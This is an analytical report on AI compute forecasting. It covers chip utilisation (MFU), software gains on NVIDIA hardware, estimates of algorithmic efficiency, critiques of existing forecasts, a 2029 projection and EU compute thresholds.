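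MLCommons didn't verify the H200 result, and the H200 may also have improved during the year, which weakens this comparison. But Patel and colleagues found no change in the H200's speed on a single server between October 2025 and February 2026, and thought it was already close to its theoretical limit. Over the same months, the B200's output per chip doubled at some speeds per user.

The same thing may be happening with Vera Rubin, whose advertised 4-bit speed is 3.3 times the GB300's. In its first MLPerf results, in September 2026, it ran DeepSeek-R1 1.7 times as fast as the GB300 offline and 2.5 times as fast in a test with strict delay limits. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* puts Rubin's best result at 3.7 times. If Rubin's offline speed increases 1.8-fold in a year, as the GB200's did, and the GB300's stays the same, Rubin will be about 3.1 times as fast offline, close to the advertised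 3.3.

Ordinary programmers may wait longer than expert teams for the speed that later software recovers. In May 2026, Pedersen and colleagues noted that PyTorch still lacked full native support for matrix multiplication in Blackwell's 4-bit format, although the first Blackwell chips date from 2024.

Developers keep changing their models, and a new design can make old tuning useless, so not every chip ends up fully tuned. The B200 was no longer a new chip when DeepSeek V4 Pro was released, but vLLM's output for the model on that chip still rose about 1.7-fold in the first six weeks. A company that always serves the latest models therefore runs immature software much of the time, however old its chips are.

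Launch figures can distort a forecast, depending on what the forecaster compares. Suppose software doubles every chip's speed in its first year. If the forecaster measures each generation at launch, the estimated speeds are half what the chips later reach, but the growth between generations is correct. If the forecaster compares a new chip at launch with an old one after a year of tuning, a real threefold gain looks like a 1.5-fold gain.

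## How much do better algorithms add, and do the gains depend on hardware?

Better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of roughly three to six each year, while chip speed per dollar improves 30% to 50% a year. Part of the algorithmic gain appears only when developers also use more compute, so it partly depends on hardware. Some of the most efficient designs also run chips at a lower MFU.

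### Converting better scores into saved compute

Nobody can read algorithmic efficiency off a single model. Researchers collect models with known training compute, release dates and test results, and fit an equation such as this one:

$$\text{score} = a \times \log_{10}(\text{compute}) + b \times \text{year} + \text{constant}$$

Here $a$ is the number of points that ten times as much compute adds, and $b$ is the number of points that newer models gain each year with the same compute. A year of better methods is therefore worth as much as a fraction $b/a$ of a tenfold increase in compute:

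$$\text{yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency} = 10^{\,b/a}$$

Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and each year of better methods adds 6. A year of better methods is then equivalent to multiplying compute by $10^{0.6}$, or about 4. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations one year would need about 2.5 × 10²⁴ the next to reach the same score.

The result is sensitive to $a$, which is hard to measure because developers used more compute nearly every year. Suppose the best models gain 13 points a year while their training compute grows fivefold. If ten times the compute adds 10 points, algorithms improve by a factor of 4 a year. If it adds 12 points, the factor is only 2.4, and if it adds 8, the factor is 8.4. To separate the effects of compute and algorithms, researchers need models trained with unusually much or unusually little compute for their time.

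### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The first estimates came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

The main historical estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They measured capability by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. They started from a scaling law that relates loss to the number of parameters and the amount of training data, and let both become more effective each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 3 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

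*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) gives the total from that study as 22,000-fold over the period, or about 2.5 times a year. It also cites Whitfill's argument that the link between compute and measured efficiency may have inflated the total about tenfold. A 2,200-fold gain would still mean a doubling every year.

Loss leaves out much of what makes recent models useful, because reinforcement learning can raise a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149.

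Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided this problem by using benchmark scores, which reflect the finished model. Benchmarks soon become too easy, so they put 38 of them on one scale, using 1,324 results from 179 models. The method gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

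The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and with a slope of 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73%. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The fit uses neither dates nor compute, so it doesn't assume the trend it is meant to measure. But it assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images. Ho and colleagues use this scale to estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold, and algorithms supply slightly more than half of the doublings.

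*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much higher gain of 16 to 60 times a year. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The estimate comes from a line fitted only to models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any model before them.

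In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader objected that the result depends mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which many people think made up for weak methods with a lot of compute. An inefficient model can be matched with less compute even if methods don't improve. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations to reach a capability that the best methods of the day could reach with 10²⁶. If methods improve sixfold in a year, a newcomer needs 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the apparent gain is 30-fold. The objection seems partly right. Dropping two data points lowered one version of the estimate from about 58 times a year to about 44, which is a big change for so few models but still far above 6.

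Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower knows the capability is within reach and can train on the leader's answers. The catch-up rate is therefore useful for estimating how soon other developers can reach today's best models, but the sixfold rate is better for estimating how much algorithms add at the frontier.

| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | Measure of capability | Unit |
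|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | about 3 | Loss after pretraining | FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | about 6 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | FLOP |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | Artificial Analysis scores | FLOP |

All three estimates count operations, so they leave out software overhead. An estimate in money would include it. Suppose a model needs a sixth of the operations it needed a year ago, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much peak speed, and MFU falls from 40% to 32%. The training cost then falls by a factor of 6 × 1.4 × 0.8, or 6.7. Someone who sees only the 6.7 can't tell how much algorithms contributed or how much the lower MFU took away.

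Overhead can still distort a FLOP estimate when outsiders calculate a model's compute from chips and hours. If they assume too high an MFU, they will overestimate the compute.

### Anthropic's models under 10²⁶ operations

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, but Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. The operation counts include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

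Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much larger. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports his view that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he can't see their data. Disclosing that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations doesn't obviously serve the company's interests. It gives competitors information, and it accompanies a proposal to lower the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, which would cover more Claude models.

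Vladimir Nesov, commenting in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more compute. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about hardware use. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Claude Opus 4 models, but he now thinks that Anthropic trained them with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, which halves the peak speed, and that utilisation was about 40% instead of 60% to 70%. He also cut his guess for the hardware from 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

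One outside estimate, in *My picture of the present in AI*, is that algorithms supply perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, compute and data together grow 3.3-fold at a 60% share and only 1.6-fold at an 80% share. Both rates are slower than the fivefold growth in training compute that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives, and Kaplan's disclosure makes slower growth easier to believe, at least at Anthropic.

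Anthropic is not short of chips, however. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s at 40% MFU takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Even at 20% MFU, it is under 3%. The rest pays for serving customers and for research, and some of that research produces the algorithmic gains, so a small final run can depend on a large amount of hardware.

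### How fast is Anthropic improving?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had examined Anthropic's pace a month earlier. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen interviews, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

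The published evidence is Anthropic's capability index, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

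METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Outsiders can't fully check either judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

METR's figure is measured in capability points, not FLOP or money. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what it implies for algorithms. She treats effective compute as training compute multiplied by algorithmic gains, which she calls "compute multipliers". If training compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers must account for all of the speedup. She estimates that they are growing 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, assuming compute used to supply between a third and a half of progress.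 If compute supplied half, for example, the multipliers would have to grow three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

These speeds are on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the pace squares the yearly growth factor. The earlier 30-fold growth in effective compute, the product of 5 for compute and 6 for algorithms, would become 900-fold. If compute still grew fivefold, algorithms would have to improve 180-fold in a year, three times the highest catch-up estimate. This calculation assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute and that Anthropic's earlier rates matched the industry's. Neither is certain, so METR's finding is good evidence of faster progress but a poor source for a yearly efficiency factor.

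In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the timing. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's trend didn't change by a similar factor until late 2025. The two companies may have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, which would explain the second jump without AI assistance. METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI played a role in late 2025. On either account, most of the speed-up came from better methods rather than more training compute.

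The fall in pretraining loss has accelerated even more. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models. They found that the logarithm of perplexity, a measure equivalent to loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, or seven times as fast. Radar Digital reports that measures of capability showed no similar acceleration. OpenAI tested the models on text from its own codebase, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of text. An efficiency estimate for 2026 based on loss would be far higher than one based on benchmarks.

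### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the historical gains by removing one improvement at a time from small models and measuring how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together they gave a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements overlap. Adding estimates from other research still left the total under 100, far below the estimated historical gain of 22,000.

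Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as runs get larger. The main one is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the scale of the largest runs of 2017, they estimate it would have needed about 77 times as much.

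The other change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended relatively large models with little data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow together. The difference hardly matters for small runs but grows with scale.

Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, all these methods together give a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352 and the better division of compute another factor of 3.7, together 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers an enormous range. Scale could therefore explain most of the historical gain, but the extrapolation doesn't prove that it does.

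If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, effective compute can't be calculated by multiplying compute by a single efficiency factor. Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as an old one in a run of 10²³ operations, and this factor doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The new method would then be 20 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁴ operations.

| | Smaller run | Larger run | Growth |
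|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Gain over the old method | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Effective compute, in old-method operations | 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 400 |

Both runs use the same method, but an analyst would still record a fourfold algorithmic gain, which came entirely from extra hardware. If the analyst then multiplied the past algorithmic trend by a slower hardware trend, the forecast would be too high, because slower hardware growth would also slow the algorithmic trend.

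The same effect changes how much overhead seems to matter. If MFU halves, the larger run does half as many operations in the same time, and the new method's advantage over the old one shrinks as well. Effective compute therefore falls by a factor of about 2.5 when measured in old-method operations, but by exactly 2 when measured in new-method operations. The model loses the same capability either way, because only the units differ. An efficiency factor is therefore safe to use only near the scale where it was measured.

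Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this distorts recent estimates much less than historical ones. He guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months, so compute grows little between comparisons. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. If the company tests its new methods at the 2025 scale, they match what the old ones do with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a 2.5-fold gain. Measured in doublings, about a quarter of the 3.3-fold gain came from the larger run.

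Recent history supports Davidson's view. Developers had finished switching to the Transformer well before 2023, so the switch can't explain a sixfold gain in the years since. Kaplan's disclosure also supports it, because Anthropic advanced the frontier with runs under 10²⁶ operations. But those runs may have grown a lot while staying under that limit, and the company hasn't said how much they grew.

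Hardware also affects how quickly researchers find better methods, because they need chips to test ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which the pace of discovery grows with the square root of researchers' labour and the square root of experiment compute. In this model, if overhead wasted half of a company's experiment compute, discovery would run at 71% of its former pace. The MFU of a final training run would not show this loss.

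### When a lower MFU is worth it

Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest case of a better method that uses chips less efficiently. They can hold more knowledge than dense models for the same amount of arithmetic, but their MFU is usually lower. The design pays off in training if the saving in operations is larger than the loss in MFU:

$$\text{net gain} = \text{gain in algorithmic efficiency} \times \frac{\text{MFU of the new design}}{\text{MFU of the old design}}$$

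Gundlach and colleagues use a factor of 2, taken from other research, for the gain from mixture-of-experts designs. In the *AsyncHZP* tests, MFU was 27% for a mixture-of-experts model and averaged 43% for two dense models. The comparison below applies these figures to H100s at $2 an hour.

| | Dense | Mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| MFU | 43% | 27% |
| Chip-hours | 6.5 million | 5.2 million |
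| Cost | $13.1 million | $10.4 million |

The developer's money goes 1.26 times as far, because a 37% loss in chip utilisation partly offsets a twofold algorithmic gain in FLOP (2 × 0.63 = 1.26). An estimate of algorithmic progress in FLOP would count only the gain, and a study of chip utilisation would count only the loss.

With these figures, the mixture-of-experts model loses its advantage when its MFU falls to 21.5%, and Beam ran at 21%. Beam's developers had another reason to choose the design, since a model with few active parameters is cheaper to run. The factor of 2 may also be too low for large models. Davidson uses a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ operations as an illustration, and at that value the design would have the advantage at any MFU above 11%.

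Developers have been activating a smaller share of their models' parameters. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* puts the active share at about one in eight for GPT-4 and one in thirty for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model. Whether such designs are worthwhile depends on the hardware, and racks of 72 linked chips removed most of the network bottleneck that had slowed them on H100s. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress since then was practical only because chipmakers improved the links between chips.

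Sometimes the design with the higher MFU is the better choice even though its algorithmic efficiency is lower, as in the 64-GPU comparison in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*.

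## How should forecasts of effective compute account for overhead?

Forecasters should give utilisation a range, as they do for chip numbers and algorithms, and assume it stays constant unless they have evidence of a trend. A wrong guess about utilisation usually moves a forecast by months, while a wrong growth rate for algorithms or spending can move it by decades.

### What existing forecasts assume

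Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI multiplied a developer's spending on a training run by the operations each dollar would buy and by the improvement in algorithms. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that the forecast treated overhead as constant, assuming buyers would always get about a third of peak speed.

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, if the true utilisation were 20% instead of a third, every date in the forecast would come about five months later. Cotra expected spending to level off at about 1% of GDP in later decades, leaving cheaper chips and better algorithms as the main sources of growth. The same error would then delay the dates by about 11 months.

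Cotra's forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten considers about twenty years too late. The main cause was Cotra's assumption that algorithms improved by 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's later data put the rate at 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 65. Even if every chip had run at its peak speed, Cotra's estimate of compute would have been too low by only a constant factor of 3. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

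Other forecasters leave utilisation out. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training runs (1.53-fold). Only 22 of the models in its dataset had utilisation estimates. Among those, utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would account for 7% of the growth in compute. Epoch AI considered the sample too small and the effect too weak to include utilisation.

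That was a sensible choice for explaining the past, but forecasters should not extend the 1.1-fold trend far into the future. Starting from 40%, utilisation would reach 80% in about seven years, and 80% is the best anyone gets from an H100 on plain matrix multiplication. The recent move to mixture-of-experts models has also lowered reported MFU.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes utilisation, ranging from 20% to 60%. It projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will rise from about 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. Epoch AI assumes that the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, so runs at 20% utilisation would reach a given size about nine months later than runs at 60%. In its sensitivity analysis, hardware efficiency, which includes utilisation, hardly affected the result. Hardware efficiency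 and training time were uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10, while investment in 2030 was uncertain by a factor of about 300.

### One constant for several kinds of work

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027. It uses 40% MFU in the chart of that growth and 30% in the company's yearly budget. At that growth rate, using 30% instead of 40% delays a given level of effective compute by about three months.

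Dean also puts MFU at 35% for pretraining, 20% for later stages of training and 10% for inference. He expects pretraining to shrink from 60% of training compute in 2024 to 5% at the end of 2027. On his figures, the average MFU of training then falls from 29% to 21%, even if nobody's software gets worse. That drop offsets another three months of growth, which a forecast with a single constant MFU would miss.

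Dean's forecast of the chip supply has held up well. He expected 18 million H100 equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. But the training runs he projected look too large. He forecast 4 × 10²⁷ operations for a model trained between July 2025 and February 2026, while Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations. The comparison is rough because Dean had OpenAI in mind rather than Anthropic, but no plausible MFU could explain a 40-fold gap. A likelier cause is the share of compute that goes into any single run. Dean assumed that training runs get 40% of the company's compute, whereas Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final runs got about 10% of its R&D compute spending in 2024.

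### When a constant cancels out

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how far AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete half of the time. Their forecast uses a simple proportion:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \text{past horizon growth} \times \frac{\text{future compute growth}}{\text{past compute growth}}$$

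The estimate of past growth comes from converting OpenAI's spending into operations, which required guesses about chips, prices and utilisation. The forecast assumes that operations per dollar will keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate.

Utilisation affects this proportion only if it changes over time, because a constant value cancels out. Suppose that after a slowdown, compute would double each year at constant utilisation, but MFU falls by 10% a year. Measured in doublings, compute and the time horizon then grow 15% more slowly, so each milestone takes 18% longer to reach. If compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, the same fall in MFU makes each milestone take only 7% longer. Growing overhead therefore delays milestones proportionally more when hardware growth is slow.

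Whitfill, Snodin and Becker expect AI agents to complete month-long tasks in 2033 if compute growth slows as OpenAI's projections imply, instead of in 2029 if the old trend continued. If model FLOP utilization (MFU) also fell by 10% a year, the delay would be roughly 6 to 18 months longer.

In their theory, wasted chips also slow research, as they do in Cotra's model. With the values in their appendix, researchers' labour makes up two thirds of the input to research and compute one third. Permanently halving usable compute would then eventually reduce effective compute by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 2.

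### How many months is a better MFU worth?

Utilisation is easier to compare with other inputs when it is converted into time. If compute grows by a factor of $g$ a year, a change in MFU is worth:

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\log(\text{new MFU} / \text{old MFU})}{\log g}$$

The fivefold rate in the table is the recent growth in training compute for the largest models. The thirtyfold rate also includes a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, and the twofold rate represents a slowdown.

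| Change in MFU | 2-fold growth a year | 5-fold growth a year | 30-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 12 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 11% to 40% | 22 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 40% to 80% | 12 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 40% to 100% | 16 months | 7 months | 3 months |

The Information reported the 11% figure for xAI. Ten months is a big gain for one company, particularly because better software needs no new chips or power plants. A gain of that size matters much less to a forecast for the whole field in 2030.

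The last row is unattainable, but it shows that raising MFU from 40% can add at most a factor of 2.5. Better algorithms give the same gain in ten months if they improve threefold a year, or in six months if they improve sixfold, and they may do so again the year after. Algorithmic efficiency must have a limit too, but nobody knows where it is. Cotra guessed that algorithms would improve by between 10-fold and 100,000-fold in total. At threefold a year, they would have passed 10-fold in about two years.

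### A projection to 2029

Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 on 20,000 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, for 100 days. The cluster's allocation rate is 95%, its goodput is 85% and its MFU is 25%, so the run uses about a fifth of the chips' peak speed and does 8.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That total would fit Kaplan's statement about Claude models. How much effective compute would a 100-day run by the same developer have in 2029?

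| Factor | 2026 | 2029, central | 2029, range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 | 97,000 | 68,000–139,000 | 2.1 |
| 16-bit peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 2,500 | 7,000 | 6,300–10,200 | 1.6 |
| Allocation rate | 95% | 95% | 90–98% | 1.1 |
| Goodput | 85% | 85% | 67–96% | 1.4 |
| MFU | 25% | 25% | 15–45% | 3.0 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 43 | 6–216 | 37 |

The chip numbers follow Epoch AI's growth rates for training runs, with its 10th and 90th percentiles as the limits. Peak speed grows 1.41-fold a year in the central case, with a range of 1.36-fold to 1.6-fold. The low end for goodput is what a 100,000-GPU cluster would get if it failed as often as Llama 3's and took ten minutes to recover. The high end is the goodput of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. The MFU range runs from the low end of Denain and Wu's assumptions to slightly above Llama 3's MFU. The allocation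 rate is mostly a guess, because few operators publish one.

The central case for algorithms uses the 3.5-fold yearly gain that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate. The range runs from 1.8-fold, the bottom of the confidence interval for 2012 to 2023, to the 6-fold estimate based on benchmarks.

In the central case, the 2029 run does 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, 13.5 times as many as in 2026. Counting better algorithms as well, its effective compute is about 580 times the 2026 level.

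If the errors in the inputs are independent, their squares add up on a logarithmic scale, and the combined range for effective compute is about 49-fold from bottom to top. Multiplying all the low ends together and then all the high ends would probably overstate the range, since the errors are unlikely to all point the same way. Uncertainty about algorithms accounts for 86% of the sum of squares, MFU for 8% and everything else for 6%. Knowing the 2029 MFU exactly would therefore shrink the range only to 42-fold, while knowing the algorithmic gain exactly would shrink it to about fourfold.

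MFU matters much more in a forecast that leaves out algorithmic progress and counts only operations. It then accounts for more than half of the uncertainty, and knowing it would narrow the range from 4.3-fold to 2.6-fold. MFU doesn't remain the largest source of hardware uncertainty, because uncertainty in growth rates compounds and MFU can't go above 100%. After about four and a half years, the range for the number of chips is wider than the threefold range for MFU, and after ten years the range for chips is 11-fold.

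The range for chips is also too narrow if investment could depart from its past trend. Epoch AI's scenarios for the largest training cluster in 2030 range from $30 billion to $1 trillion. With that 33-fold range for chips, investment would add about as much uncertainty to the forecast as algorithms, and MFU would account for an even smaller share.

The factors also aren't fully independent. Switching to mixture-of-experts models raises algorithmic efficiency but lowers MFU, so high values of one tend to come with low values of the other. The combined range is therefore slightly narrower than calculated.

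### Mistakes that change the answer

Several common mistakes cause larger errors than a poor guess about MFU.

Forecasters can count the gain from a shorter number format twice. Epoch AI starts its projection with an H100 that delivers about 495 trillion FLOP/s, which is either 50% of the 16-bit peak or 25% of the 8-bit peak. Applying the 50% to the 8-bit peak would double the estimate for the same chip. A forecaster should raise the peak for a new format only if developers get more operations per second from it. Even the simplest program gains less than advertised. For large matrix multiplications on a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues found that 8-bit numbers were 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit ones, and 4-bit numbers 3.4 times as fast, instead of 2 and 4 times.

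Forecasts should not mix estimates in money with estimates in FLOP. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites research finding that the price of a fixed level of capability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. On one test of scientific knowledge, algorithms contributed only about 3.2-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8) once the effect of hardware is removed. A forecaster who multiplies a fall in price by the improvement in chips' price-performance counts hardware progress twice. Prices also fall when providers cut their margins, or when developers spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. The paper cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut inference compute tenfold.

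Applying a training MFU to inference greatly overestimates the number of tokens processed. Dean assumes that OpenAI used about 75,000 H100s to serve customers in 2024, and that at 10% utilisation they processed about 2 trillion tokens a day. At the 35% he uses for pretraining, the same chips would have processed 7 trillion. For the AI systems that do research in his scenario, he counts chips by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed. The inference chip he expects in 2027 equals 100 H100s in speed but 200 in bandwidth, so the choice of unit changes the estimate by a factor of two.

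Launch figures understate what a chip will do over its life. If a chip's speed rises steadily to 1.8 times its launch speed over the first year, as the GB200's did on DeepSeek-R1, and then stays there, its average speed over four years is 1.7 times its launch speed.

A forecast of a training run's compute needs that run's own chip count and MFU, because a company's whole fleet also runs experiments, serves users and includes idle chips. If all 500,000 of xAI's GPUs were H100s, they would do about 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at the fleet's 11% MFU. If a tenth of them trained the final model at 25% MFU, the run would do only 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Applying the fleet's 11% to those 50,000 chips would give less than half of the run's real compute.

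### Is it worth tracking achieved compute?

Forecasts could use measurements of utilisation instead of guesses. *Transformative AI and Compute* asked researchers in 2021 to publish the operations, number format, hardware and, ideally, the utilisation of each training run. It also suggested software that would record compute automatically, as it does a model's errors, and a rule at major conferences requiring authors to publish the figures. The series' appendix proposes MLPerf training times as another measure, since they already include the effects of communication and software. However, MLPerf results come from expert teams, so they would overstate what ordinary runs achieve.

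Reported MFU is a weak basis for such records, because most workloads on NVIDIA's own clusters did not report it, and some of the reported figures were badly wrong. Besides the job with the threefold overstatement, Pedersen and colleagues describe an 8-billion-parameter model that combined several kinds of layer. The software counted every layer as an ordinary attention layer with a dense network and reported an MFU of 24.5%, while the chips' counters showed 15.6%. After engineers corrected the formula, the figures reported for later runs of a similar model were within about a percentage point of the counters.

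Operators can read the counters every 30 seconds without changing any training code. The counters are also most accurate for the large jobs that matter most to forecasters. In NVIDIA's sample, the average gap between the software and counter measurements was under five percentage points in every group of jobs with at least 768 GPUs. Across 174 jobs in a month of training on 6,144 GPUs, the correlation between the two measures was 0.98.

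The record must state the number format along with the counter reading, because the same reading can correspond to different numbers of operations. An H100 with a reading of 40% does about 400 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 800 trillion with 8-bit ones. The counters also include recomputed work and padding, and the company that owns the chips controls the readings.

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep utilisation secret, since competitors could use it to work out how much compute a developer really has. A less revealing record would contain only the number of operations, chip-hours and the number format for each large run. Anyone could then calculate the MFU without developers disclosing their model's size or design. These records would greatly help forecasters of training compute but, as the projection to 2029 shows, would do little for forecasters of effective compute.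 Within a few years, they would also show whether MFU is rising or falling, which can't be determined from Epoch AI's 22 models.

### Rules that depend on compute thresholds

Whether a rule applies to a model can depend on utilisation. Under the EU's AI law, extra obligations begin at 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and explain how it estimated the compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission lets providers base the estimate on either their chips or the model's design. The total also includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

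Suppose the chips in a training run could have done 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at peak speed. At 30% utilisation, the run did 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the 10²⁵ threshold. At 60%, it did 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the provider has to notify the Commission. Utilisation usually ranges from 20% to 60%, so any run with a peak capacity between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ could fall on either side of the threshold. Training compute grows by that factor of three in about eight months.

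*Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of mixture-of-experts models, shows how much the estimate can vary. The developer used utilisation it had measured on a smaller model to estimate 4.6 × 10²³ operations for the larger one. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout would have given less than half as much. Both figures are far below the legal threshold of 10²⁵, so the difference had no legal effect. The measured utilisation is surprisingly high, at 85% for one stage of training. That is more than an H100 achieves on plain matrix multiplication, so the developer may have measured how busy the chips were rather than MFU.

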